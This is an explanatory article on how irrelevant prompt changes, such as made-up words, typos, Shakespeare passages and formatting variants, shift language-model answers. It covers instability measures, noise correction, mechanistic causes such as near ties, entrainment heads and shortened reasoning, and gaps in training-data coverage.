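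Adding made-up words corrected one of GPT-5.4's answers and made another wrong. One question asked which of several vowels has no vertical axis of symmetry, and the options included E and Z. Without the added words, GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel. With them, it correctly chose E. The other question was 22 / 2 + 9. Without the added words, GPT-5.4 first answered 19, then corrected itself to 20. With them, it calculated 11 + 9 as 19 and didn't correct the mistake.

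### Two measures of change per question

For each question, Zhang and colleagues calculate the change in accuracy:

change = accuracy with added text − accuracy without it

They then summarize the changes in two ways. For N questions,

instability = (sum of the absolute changes) / N

worst-tail degradation = −(sum of the m lowest changes) / m

where m is a tenth of N, rounded up. Instability counts gains and losses alike. Worst-tail degradation is the average drop among the 10% of questions that lost the most.

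Here is an invented example with five questions.

| Question | Correct without added text | Correct with added text | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 | −50 |
| 3 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +40 |
| 4 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | +10 |
| 5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The model gives 56 correct replies out of 100 in both conditions, so its average accuracy doesn't change. Instability is (0 + 50 + 40 + 10 + 0) / 5 = 20 points. The worst tail is a tenth of the five questions, rounded up to one. That is question 2, so worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

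Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that both measures miss errors that occur whether or not the text is present, like those on question 5.

The measures also miss some sensitivity. Each question's change in accuracy is averaged over ten texts, so if five texts raised accuracy by 30 points and the other five lowered it by 30, the measured change would be zero. Instability here means the average effect of adding unrelated text to the prompt.

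### Estimating the noise floor

Both measures show large changes even when the added text has no effect. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time. Two batches of 20 runs on the identical prompt will usually give different counts. The standard deviation of the difference is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.158, or about 16 percentage points. Over many such questions, the positive and negative differences cancel in the average, but the absolute differences still average about 13 points. Selecting the worst tenth exaggerates the change further because those questions had the unluckiest draws. If every question were like this one, the worst tenth would seem to fall by about 28 points through chance alone.

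The noise floor can vary widely between benchmarks. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) ran an unchanged model twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 331 answers flipped between runs, all but three of them on MATH.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the floor for each model and benchmark from the runs without added text:

1. For each question, they take the 20 results from the clean prompt.
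2. They draw at random from those results to create a fake "clean" group and ten fake "added text" groups. Any difference between these groups is chance, since all the results came from the same prompt.
3. They compute instability and worst-tail degradation for the fake data.
4. They repeat this 1,000 times, average the results and subtract them from the values they actually observed.

GPT-5.5's worst tail on MMLU-Pro, for example, appeared to fall by 20.6 points. It fell by 10.6 points in the fake experiments, so about half of the apparent drop was noise, leaving 10.0 points.

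Subtraction is a rough correction, and Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't give an unbiased estimate. As a check, they used half of the runs to choose the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure its drop, so that bad luck in choosing the questions wouldn't carry over to the measurement. This method gave a larger drop than subtraction in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, the drop was 12.0 points instead of 10.0. Reynolds notes that the tenth chosen from noisy data may not be the true worst tenth. But the true worst tenth can only have fallen further, so the subtracted figures are probably a little too low.

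### Steady averages, unsteady answers

The table gives each model's range across the four benchmarks, in percentage points, after the noise correction.

| Model | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.9 to +0.6 | 1.4 to 4.9 | 4.3 to 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 to +0.4 | 2.3 to 6.2 | 7.4 to 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.9 to 0.0 | 1.0 to 5.6 | 5.4 to 22.7 |
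| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −5.9 to +0.2 | 1.2 to 6.9 | 4.2 to 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | −1.1 to +0.6 | 2.5 to 6.6 | 15.6 to 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 to 0.0 | 2.7 to 11.3 | 12.2 to 53.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.1 to −0.2 | 0.8 to 3.6 | 3.3 to 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −2.0 to +8.5 | 3.1 to 13.6 | 10.6 to 34.4 |

GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro is the clearest case of gains and losses cancelling out. Its average accuracy didn't change, but accuracy on its worst tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest model without reasoning. Accuracy on its worst tenth fell by 10.0 to 12.2 points on three of the four benchmarks. The drop was only 4.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but accuracy there had little room to fall because the model originally answered just 12.9% of questions correctly.

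The average moved by less than a point in 21 of the 32 combinations, but some changes were much larger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond from text that contained nothing useful, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA. Reynolds calculates a median change of 0.68 points in the average and a median instability of 6.78, though the instability figure appears to include the noise. With the corrected values, the median instability is about 4 points, still six times the median change in the average.

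The 10% of questions that gained most and the 10% that lost most together accounted for 88% of the total absolute change.

GPT-5.5 also classified the errors behind GPT-5.4's largest changes. On MMLU-Pro, 62% of the errors that appeared with the added text were calculation mistakes, like the 11 + 9 above. On SimpleQA, 96% were factual errors. The made-up words seem to have changed how likely each benchmark's usual mistakes were, without introducing a new kind of mistake.

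### Different questions for different models

Zhang and colleagues correlated the changes per question between every pair of models and found an average correlation of 0.00 on both MMLU-Pro (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02) and SimpleQA. Developers therefore can't identify the vulnerable questions once and monitor the same set for every model.

Noisy measurements push correlations towards zero, so noise could hide agreement between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.60 to 0.87 on MMLU-Pro. With data that reliable, a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would still be measured as at least 0.22, so noise does not explain the lack of agreement.

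Even with a correlation of zero, the same questions could be unstable in every model but move in different directions. The overlap between the models' most damaged questions suggests that this happens only a little. On MMLU-Pro, two models shared an average of about 8 of their 50 most damaged questions (the worst tenth), compared with 5 expected by chance. The overlap for the most improved questions was just as small.

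*What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) reports more agreement between model setups on a different benchmark, in which models answer questions about documents. The items least stable for one setup were also among the least stable for another 5.6 times as often as chance would predict, even among items of similar difficulty. This comparison ranks items by how unstable they are, regardless of whether they got better or worse. It also includes few setups, and some of the shared instability may come from the infrastructure that ran the models. Still, the result makes the zero correlation harder to generalize beyond short standalone questions.

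Zhang and colleagues also looked for ways to predict which of GPT-5.4's results would change when unrelated text was added. Results were no more likely to change on questions that judges had flagged as ambiguous. They did change more on questions that the model already answered inconsistently without added text, with a correlation of 0.21 when inconsistency and change were measured in separate runs. Measuring both in the same runs could produce a correlation as high as 0.66, but most of that was shared noise. Inconsistency didn't predict whether results would improve or worsen.

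### Length and reasoning

Ten tokens of made-up words were enough to cause measurable instability on MMLU-Pro, and longer texts generally caused more. GPT-5.4's worst tail kept getting worse up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100.

The length of the unrelated text also influenced which questions were affected. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those caused by 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08. A model that answers a question correctly after a short unrelated text may therefore still get it wrong after a long one.

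Letting the models reason helped a great deal. Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced both measures and nearly closed the gap with GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort didn't shrink the worst tail further for either model. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

GPT-4.1 has no built-in reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues asked it to think step by step. Its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 22.7 to 3.7 on GPQA Diamond, but only from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. The standard prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation, and models often named an option before working anything out. Writing the steps first can prevent an arithmetic slip but does less for a misremembered fact, which would explain the smaller gain on SimpleQA. Written reasoning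 helped Claude Opus 4.5 much less with typos, perhaps because a typo damages the question that the reasoning starts from.

Long unrelated text can also shorten a model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave five reasoning models 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems preceded by long passages of Shakespeare.

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
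|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

Here the averages did fall, by 2.5 to 9.8 points. In traces from another model, Qwen3 32B, Rodionov and colleagues found that most of the missing reasoning would have come after the first candidate answer, where the model normally checks its work. They also ran 30 of the olympiad problems 50 times each on two models, and the losses were mainly on the medium and hard problems.

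Question difficulty probably explains much of the contrast with Zhang and colleagues' results. At high effort, GPT-5.4 used about 500 reasoning tokens on an MMLU-Pro question, and the made-up words slightly lengthened its reasoning. The same words shortened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by a fifth at high effort, but its average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. A model can check its work less on an easier question and still answer correctly.

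### Instability at each stage of training

The developers of OLMo 3, a family of open models, publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Zhang and colleagues used these to follow the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on 500 MMLU questions with 1,000 tokens of unrelated text added.

Instability and worst-tail degradation both rose gradually during pretraining, the first large pass over text, as the model got better at the questions. They jumped early in midtraining, a later stage that uses more selective data, then settled at lower values. They rose again in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples of good replies, while accuracy changed only modestly. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two replies, increased both accuracy and instability.

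In two other model families, the worst-tail figure also rose with post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. It went from 13.7 to 21.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B and from 24.5 to 40.7 for Gemma 4 12B. Post-training also changed which questions were affected, since the changes in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma correlated at only 0.01.

The choice of midtraining data may also affect stability. One OLMo checkpoint scored 25.4%, about the same as guessing. Training it mainly on question-answering data raised accuracy to 44.9%, with a worst-tail figure of 20.0 points. Training it mainly on mathematics and code instead gave 43.1% accuracy and a worst-tail figure of 16.1 points. The final mixture of both was the most accurate, at 47.4%, and the least stable, at 22.1 points. These differences are only suggestive because there was one checkpoint per mixture.

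Unlike in the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran these tests by fixing the opening of each reply and reading off the probability of the correct option letter. This avoids sampling noise, but it is close to the automatic scoring that exaggerated brittleness in the study by Hua and colleagues. Part of the rise during post-training could also reflect greater confidence rather than a new weakness. If post-training makes a model more confident, the same shift between two options produces a bigger swing in probability.

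Rodionov and colleagues also measured the average accuracy of OLMo 3's long-reasoning branch on MATH problems. Long unrelated text lowered accuracy by 3.1 points after supervised fine-tuning, 2.5 after preference training and 2.0 in the finished model. So later training doesn't make every effect of unrelated text worse.

### From made-up words to real text

Random letters contain no hints, competing instructions or misleading facts, so if starting a conversation with 10,000 tokens of them changes a model's accuracy, the change comes from the presence of the text and not from its content. But users don't start conversations this way, and the unrelated text in ordinary use has meaning and often resembles the task. Tests with random letters therefore don't measure how often unrelated text causes errors in ordinary use.

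To narrow that gap, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with three kinds of text besides made-up words: random tokens from a real vocabulary, random webpages, and a conversation in which it had answered 20 other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability and a damaged tail on both MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, and the earlier questions caused the most instability. Made-up words caused the worst tail on MMLU-Pro but the mildest on SimpleQA, so how they compare with other text depends on the benchmark.

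Different kinds of unrelated text affected partly overlapping sets of questions. The changes they caused correlated at an average of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, though sampling noise lowers both figures. In a similar test on OLMo 3 without that noise, the average correlation was 0.70. A test with made-up words can therefore find some of the questions that webpages would disturb, but it will miss others.

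Natural text can also lower the average. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents to 11 benchmarks and tested seven reasoning models, most of them from 2025. Every model lost accuracy on GPQA Diamond, from 2.9 points for gpt-oss-120b to 26.8 for a small Qwen3 model. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4% to 72.0%.

The overall losses that Lee and colleagues report depend partly on how they averaged the scores. They found that random documents cut the overall score of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 64%. They combined its 11 scores with a harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down, and the model's score on one customer-service task fell from 10.2% to 1.7%. With an ordinary average of the same 11 scores, the loss is about 25%.

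As the added text became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models produced more reasoning, apparently because they treated the text as possible evidence. When Rodionov and colleagues added Shakespeare, the models briefly dismissed it as irrelevant and then reasoned for less time than usual. Both kinds of text lowered accuracy, so the length of the reasoning is a poor way to detect the problem.

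## How a small change becomes a different answer inside the model

A typo and a page of made-up words affect the answer in the same way. Both change the tokens the model receives, the tokens change the numbers it computes, and those numbers determine the next token. Researchers can measure each stage in open-weight models. Some have also overwritten or switched off part of a model to see whether its output changes, which gives stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between two measurements.

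### From characters to scores

Tokenizers often split words in places that mean nothing to a reader. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *Llama See, Llama Do* that the first token of "Abuja" is "Abu" for Llama 3.1 8B. To complete "The capital of Nigeria is the city of" correctly, the model has to pick "Abu" before the rest of the name.

A typo changes how the tokenizer splits a word, so "plnaet" might become "pl", "na" and "et". The model looks up each token in a table of vectors, which are long lists of numbers learned in training. It now starts with three vectors for fragments found in many unrelated words, instead of one vector associated with planets.

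A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the model can often piece the misspelled word together. But it rarely produces exactly the same numbers as it would for the correct spelling. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last token, called the hidden state, into a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

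Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, measured how far different kinds of edits move the hidden state in 11 small open-weight models, making one to three edits per prompt. In most cases typos moved it furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by replaced words. Similarly, Brittlebench found that typos lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did for most models.

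Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typos to broken tokenization. This is plausible, since a replaced word usually consists of ordinary tokens, but they didn't isolate the effect of tokenization. A direct test would give a model correctly spelled words split into unusual tokens. Their results on shifted word positions don't help either, because they report in the main text that shifting the tokens of a template moves the hidden state more than replacing a word does, but report the opposite for every model in the appendix.

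### Near ties

When only two options are in play, their probabilities depend on the gap between their logits:

probability of the leading option = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The table shows what happens when a change to the prompt moves the gap by 0.15 against the leading option.

| Gap before | Probability before | Gap after | Probability after | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.05 | 48.8% | Changes |
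| 4 | 98.2% | 3.85 | 97.9% | Stays |

In the first row, greedy decoding turns a shift of less than four percentage points into a different answer.

Real shifts can be far larger than the 0.15 in the table. Niu and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for the capitals of countries, with and without a distracting sentence about another country. The sentence raised the average logit of the wrong capital from 8.75 to 12.99 and that of the correct one from 19.51 to 20.68. The gap therefore shrank by 3.07, from 10.76 to 7.69, but the correct token still ranked first. The gap was much smaller on some other questions. When the model had to name the colour of a fruit's inside, the average gap after a distracting sentence was 0.97.

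GPT-5.4's inconsistency on questions without added text only weakly predicted which answers changed when text was added. The correlation was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation. If near ties were the whole explanation, the correlation should be stronger. Measurement noise lowers it, but there are other reasons to expect a weak relationship. The gap between the leading options determines how large a shift it takes to change the answer, but the size of the shift also varies from question to question. The model also chooses a token at every step of a written answer, so the share of 20 finished answers that are correct is a crude measure of the gap at any one step.

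### Estimating the shift

Liu and Chu offer an account of how large the shift can be. They treat the part of the model after a given layer as a smooth function of the hidden state h. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates such a function near one point by a straight line:

change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

Here Δh is the difference between the hidden states of two variants, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the log probability of a chosen token changes with each number in h. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A standard inequality then gives a ceiling, where the bars denote the length of a vector:

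|change in log probability| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. If g = (0.3, −0.4) and Δh = (0.2, 0.1), the estimated change is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02. The vectors' lengths are 0.5 and 0.224, so the ceiling is their product, 0.11, more than five times the estimated change. The estimate is far below the ceiling because the hidden state moved mostly in a direction that hardly affects this token. A high ceiling therefore means a large change is possible, but doesn't show that one occurs.

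If this account is right, models with a higher ceiling will be more sensitive to irrelevant changes, and bringing the two hidden states closer together will make the outputs more alike. Liu and Chu tested it on 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks.

Liu and Chu first followed the hidden states through the layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between variants grew from nearly 0 to about 70 while the gradient shrank, and the ceiling rose overall. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier gathers pictures of the same class together. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they scaled the classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits any distance to 2. They can't have scaled the language models' vectors the same way, since the distance reached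 70. Hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer, so some of the growth in distance may only reflect growth in length.

They also compared the average ceiling with PromptSensiScore, an existing measure of how often variants of the same question differ in correctness. The two rose together within each model family, but each family included only two or three models, too few to establish a trend.

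In the third check, Liu and Chu ran one variant up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with that of another variant, and let the remaining layers continue. The table gives the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer for Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge.

| Where they overwrote the hidden state | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 |
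| Halfway | 1.06 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 |

All 11 models showed this pattern on all four benchmarks, which confirms that differences between hidden states cause differences in the output. Some result like this was inevitable, though, because overwriting the state just before the output would make the outputs identical. The experiment doesn't test whether the straight-line approximation is accurate.

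The starting difference of 2.49 is equivalent to a twelvefold difference in probability, but it may not come entirely from changed answers. Some templates end with "Answer:" and others stop right after the last option, so part of the difference may reflect the problem with scoring by probabilities that Hua and colleagues found.

The two-option example also shows where a first-order approximation stops being valid. At a gap of 0.1, the approximation predicts that a shift of 0.15 will lower the leading option's log probability by 0.071, and the true drop is 0.074. At a gap of 4, it predicts that a shift of 8 will lower the log probability by 0.14, which would leave the option at 85%. In fact the gap becomes −4, the probability falls to 1.8% and the log probability drops by 4.0. The true change is far above the ceiling because the ceiling applies only to the approximation, not to the model.

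Two hidden states 70 units apart may not be close enough for the linear approximation to hold. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the approximation may introduce errors and plan to add second-order terms. They also plan to extend the analysis from a single next token to longer answers.

### One early difference in a long answer

A model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. If a typo in the prompt changes the fifth token of a solution, that change affects the choice of every later token, so two nearly identical prompts can lead to quite different solutions.

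A simple calculation shows how small risks add up. Suppose a solution has 200 steps and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. The share of solutions with at least one error is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18.1%

If an irrelevant change raised the risk per step to 0.15%, the share would be 25.9%. Accuracy would fall by almost eight points, even though the increase would be too small to notice in any one step.

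This calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors are independent, that any error ruins the answer, and that the model never repairs one. In real reasoning, hard steps carry most of the risk, a wrong intermediate result makes further errors more likely, some errors never affect the final answer, and models correct some of their own mistakes. If checking repaired half of the errors, the risk per step would fall to 0.05% and 9.5% of solutions would fail. If unrelated text then disrupted the checking so that it repaired only a quarter of the errors, 13.9% would fail, even though no step had become harder.

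Rodionov and colleagues found evidence of such disruption. They had Qwen3 32B reason through MATH problems placed after unrelated text or an earlier conversation, then removed the last 64 tokens of its reasoning. The model then wrote 64 new tokens with different amounts of unrelated text before the problem.

| Share of the new endings | No unrelated text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
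| Reasoning finished | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Contained "wait" | 11% | 10% | 5% |
| Contained "but" | 46% | 38% | 20% |

The reasoning up to the cut was identical in all three columns, so the unrelated text itself made the model stop sooner and express fewer doubts. It also raised the model's stated confidence. For reasoning written after unrelated text, the model gave its highest confidence score in 41.2% of cases when that text was absent and in 85.4% when 16,000 tokens of it were present. Overconfidence may be why the model stops early, but Rodionov and colleagues didn't change the model's confidence directly, so they showed only a correlation.

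They also tested whether more checking would restore the lost accuracy. They added "Wait, let's check everything again." to complete reasoning that two models had written after passages of Shakespeare.

| Accuracy on olympiad problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| After Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare kept | 68.3% | 68.5% |
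| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

An extra check recovered most of Gemma's loss when the Shakespeare text was removed, but less than a quarter when it was left in. The unrelated text therefore made Gemma's checks less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen recovered little either way, which suggests that many of its solutions must have gone wrong in a way that a late check didn't repair.

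Shorter reasoning doesn't always reduce accuracy. The largest cut was on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 74% fewer reasoning tokens after an earlier, unrelated exchange, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Rodionov and colleagues don't explain what happens inside the models to shorten the reasoning.

### Copying from earlier text

Niu and colleagues found a simpler effect of earlier text, which they named contextual entrainment and traced to particular attention heads. A token gets a higher logit merely because it has already appeared in the prompt. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", becomes more likely as the answer to an unrelated question. The probability of such a token typically started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, which in most cases still left it far too unlikely to be picked.

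False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. After "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", Llama 3.1 8B still completed the sentence about Nigeria with "Abu", but Moscow was only 2.00 logits behind. Berlin was even closer, at 0.86, so the distraction also raised the logit of a related answer that the model couldn't have copied from the prompt.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues searched for a small set whose removal would favour the correct capital over the distracting one. The search identified 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, and they set the output of those heads to zero. On facts that the search hadn't used, the average gap after a distracting sentence widened from 7.69 to 13.20, and the distracting token fell from about 38th place to about 1,290th. Performance on spelling correction and translation dropped by no more than about three points. This intervention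 shows that the heads contribute to the effect. But the gap ended up wider than the 10.76 measured without a distracting sentence, so removing the heads did more than cancel the distraction.

The search found a different set of heads for each kind of fact, and Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to the task. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) revises this conclusion, using the same model and 19 kinds of relation. Zheng and Shi switched off a set of 80 heads and measured how much of the gap lost to a distracting sentence came back, with 1 meaning all of it.

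| Heads switched off | Share of the lost gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| Found on the tested relation alone | 1.40 |
| Rarely found by the separate searches | 0.08 |

A shared set of heads thus worked about as well as sets tailored to each relation. Heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation, so the effect isn't completely general. Values above 1 mean these interventions overshot too.

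Larger models can be better than smaller ones at resisting entrainment by false statements but worse at resisting entrainment by random words. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from the 2023 Cerebras-GPT family. A false statement raised the logit of its wrong answer by 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, but by only 2.30 in the largest, with 13 billion. The effect of a random word rose from 0.82 in the smallest model to 1.97 in the largest. A second family, Pythia, showed the same pattern.

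Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger tendencies to copy earlier tokens and to filter out statements that conflict with stored knowledge. The researchers measured only outputs and didn't intervene on either tendency, so this is an interpretation. The models they tested are also too old and too small for the results to predict how current models behave.

Entrainment matters most when the unrelated text contains a plausible wrong answer, as a retrieved document about another city might. It hardly explains why strings such as "grfogdm" changed GPT-5.4's arithmetic, because those strings didn't contain the wrong answers.

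### Gains from meaningless tokens

Unrelated text can also raise average accuracy. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a long string of slashes before mathematics problems. All six models they tested improved on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024, by 0.2 to 5.2 points, averaged over five runs.

The size of the gain is uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer in a single run raises the five-run average by 0.7 points. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.3 points in one of the paper's comparisons and 1.9 in another. Shi, Wan and colleagues report that the effect depends heavily on the length and position of the inserted string. If they chose a string that worked well, some of the gain may come from that choice.

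Their explanation starts with the attention heads. A head combines information from earlier tokens using weights that add up to 1, so the slashes must take some weight away from the question. Since the slashes are identical, they add nearly the same vector each time:

new output = λ × old output + constant shift

If the slashes take 10% of the weight, λ is 0.9. Shi, Wan and colleagues found that this change leaves fewer values close to zero later in the first layer. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions have more of these near-zero values than other tokens. Shi, Wan and colleagues suggest that strengthening them helps the model reason, but the pattern across types of token is only a correlation.

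They then pushed near-zero values away from zero without adding any slashes. This raised or maintained the scores of all seven models across the reasoning benchmarks. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 10.0% to 23.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of four problems out of 30.

The intervention shows that changing these values can improve scores, but not that slashes improve them in the same way. To test that, the researchers would have to add the slashes, restore the original values in the first layer and check whether the gain disappears. The reported gains are averages, so the slashes may also have made some correct answers wrong, as the made-up words did with GPT-5.4.

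## Why training data leave gaps

A typo or a new separator changes the tokens a model receives, and training has to teach the model to give the same answer anyway. The coverage argument explains why nobody can count on training to do this for every prompt. Coverage is how much of the range of inputs met in use a set of examples represents. The argument has three premises:

1. People can send a model far more different prompts than its training data contain.
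2. Training corrects the model directly only on the examples in those data.
3. Many ways of responding fit the examples equally well but disagree on other prompts.

Therefore, a model can do well on all its training examples and still change its answer when a prompt varies in an irrelevant way.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose every multiple-choice question in a training set has line breaks between the options. A model could answer every question correctly by always choosing the correct option, or by choosing the correct option when line breaks separate the options and the first option when commas do. The examples alone don't determine which rule it learns. It will probably learn something closer to the first, simpler rule, but that depends on how it generalizes.

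In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ask how anyone can understand a system with a potentially infinite scope by running a finite number of tests. They were concerned with how to choose informative tests, but a finite set of training examples also can't cover every possible input.

### Counting the variants of one question

The first premise is easy to underestimate because people rarely notice the choices they make when they write a prompt. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) lists several: the language a multilingual user picks, the phrasing, the formatting, typos and the context, such as standing instructions. Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type a full question or just "capital scotland".

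The table gives a sense of the numbers by counting a few ordinary choices about the layout and instructions of the planet question from the first section.

| Choice | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Separator between the options | 6 | Line break, comma, semicolon |
| Capitals | 4 | Normal, all lower case, all upper case |
| Spacing | 5 | No space after the label, one space, two spaces |
| Label style | 4 | "A)", "A.", "(A)", "1)" |
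| Order of the four options | 24 | Mercury first, Mercury last |
| Wording of the instruction | 10 | "Choose one option.", "Which answer is correct?" |

Any choice in one row can go with any choice in the others, so the number of variants is

6 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 24 × 10 = 115,200

None of these contains a spelling mistake. The seven words of the question offer 21 places to swap two neighbouring letters, as in "plnaet". Allowing at most one swap multiplies the count by 22, to 2,534,400.

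If each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions had that many variants, the benchmark would grow to about 35 billion prompts, or 1.4 trillion tokens at 40 tokens each. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, the company trained its open models on "trillions of tokens", so the variants of one benchmark would approach the size of a whole training set.

### Why models don't need every variant

The count overstates the problem because a model can generalize. If it handled each row of the table separately, it would have to learn 6 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 24 + 10 = 53 settings instead of 115,200 combinations. McCoy and colleagues note that neural networks usually perform well on new examples that resemble ones they have seen. Consistent with this, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only a few points in Brittlebench when typos affected about half the words.

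The coverage argument therefore shows that failures are possible but not that they are common, because its premises also hold for a model that answers every variant correctly. To explain brittleness, researchers have to find out where generalization fails.

Unusual combinations of prompt features are one likely gap in training data. Some pairs of changes cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy far more than either change alone, so that model didn't handle each change separately. Combinations also become rare quickly as features are added. If three unusual features each appear in 1% of prompts, independently of one another, all three appear together in only one prompt in a million.

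### Common and rare text

McCoy and colleagues studied how the frequency of text affects accuracy in five models from 2023 and 2024. One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was unlikely.

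The likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", came from news stories. The researchers made unlikely ones by replacing some words and then shuffling the result, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The next table gives more of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when common | Accuracy when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
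| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | The answer | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, a word game | The version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a message with a shift of 13 | The prompt | 21% | 11% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an output into two parts:

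P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first part on the right measures how well the output matches the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. If the model could match a coded message to its answer perfectly, every wrong answer would have a match of zero and its frequency wouldn't matter. When the matching is imperfect, the model can choose a wrong answer because that answer is common.

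In one test, the correct answer said that names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the match is 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 for "changed", but that "changed" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying match by relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.02 × 100 = 2 for "changed", so the wrong word gets a probability of 2 / 2.9, or 69%.

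The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. A shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, but it is far rarer online, where people use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints and other spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, but less than 3% with any other shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general method.

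These results support the idea that uneven training data cause uneven performance, but they apply only partly to irrelevant changes, which make a prompt less common without changing the correct answer. When McCoy and colleagues varied only how common the prompt was, accuracy changed little or not at all on most tasks. The main exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, which a model can't work out and must have seen in training.

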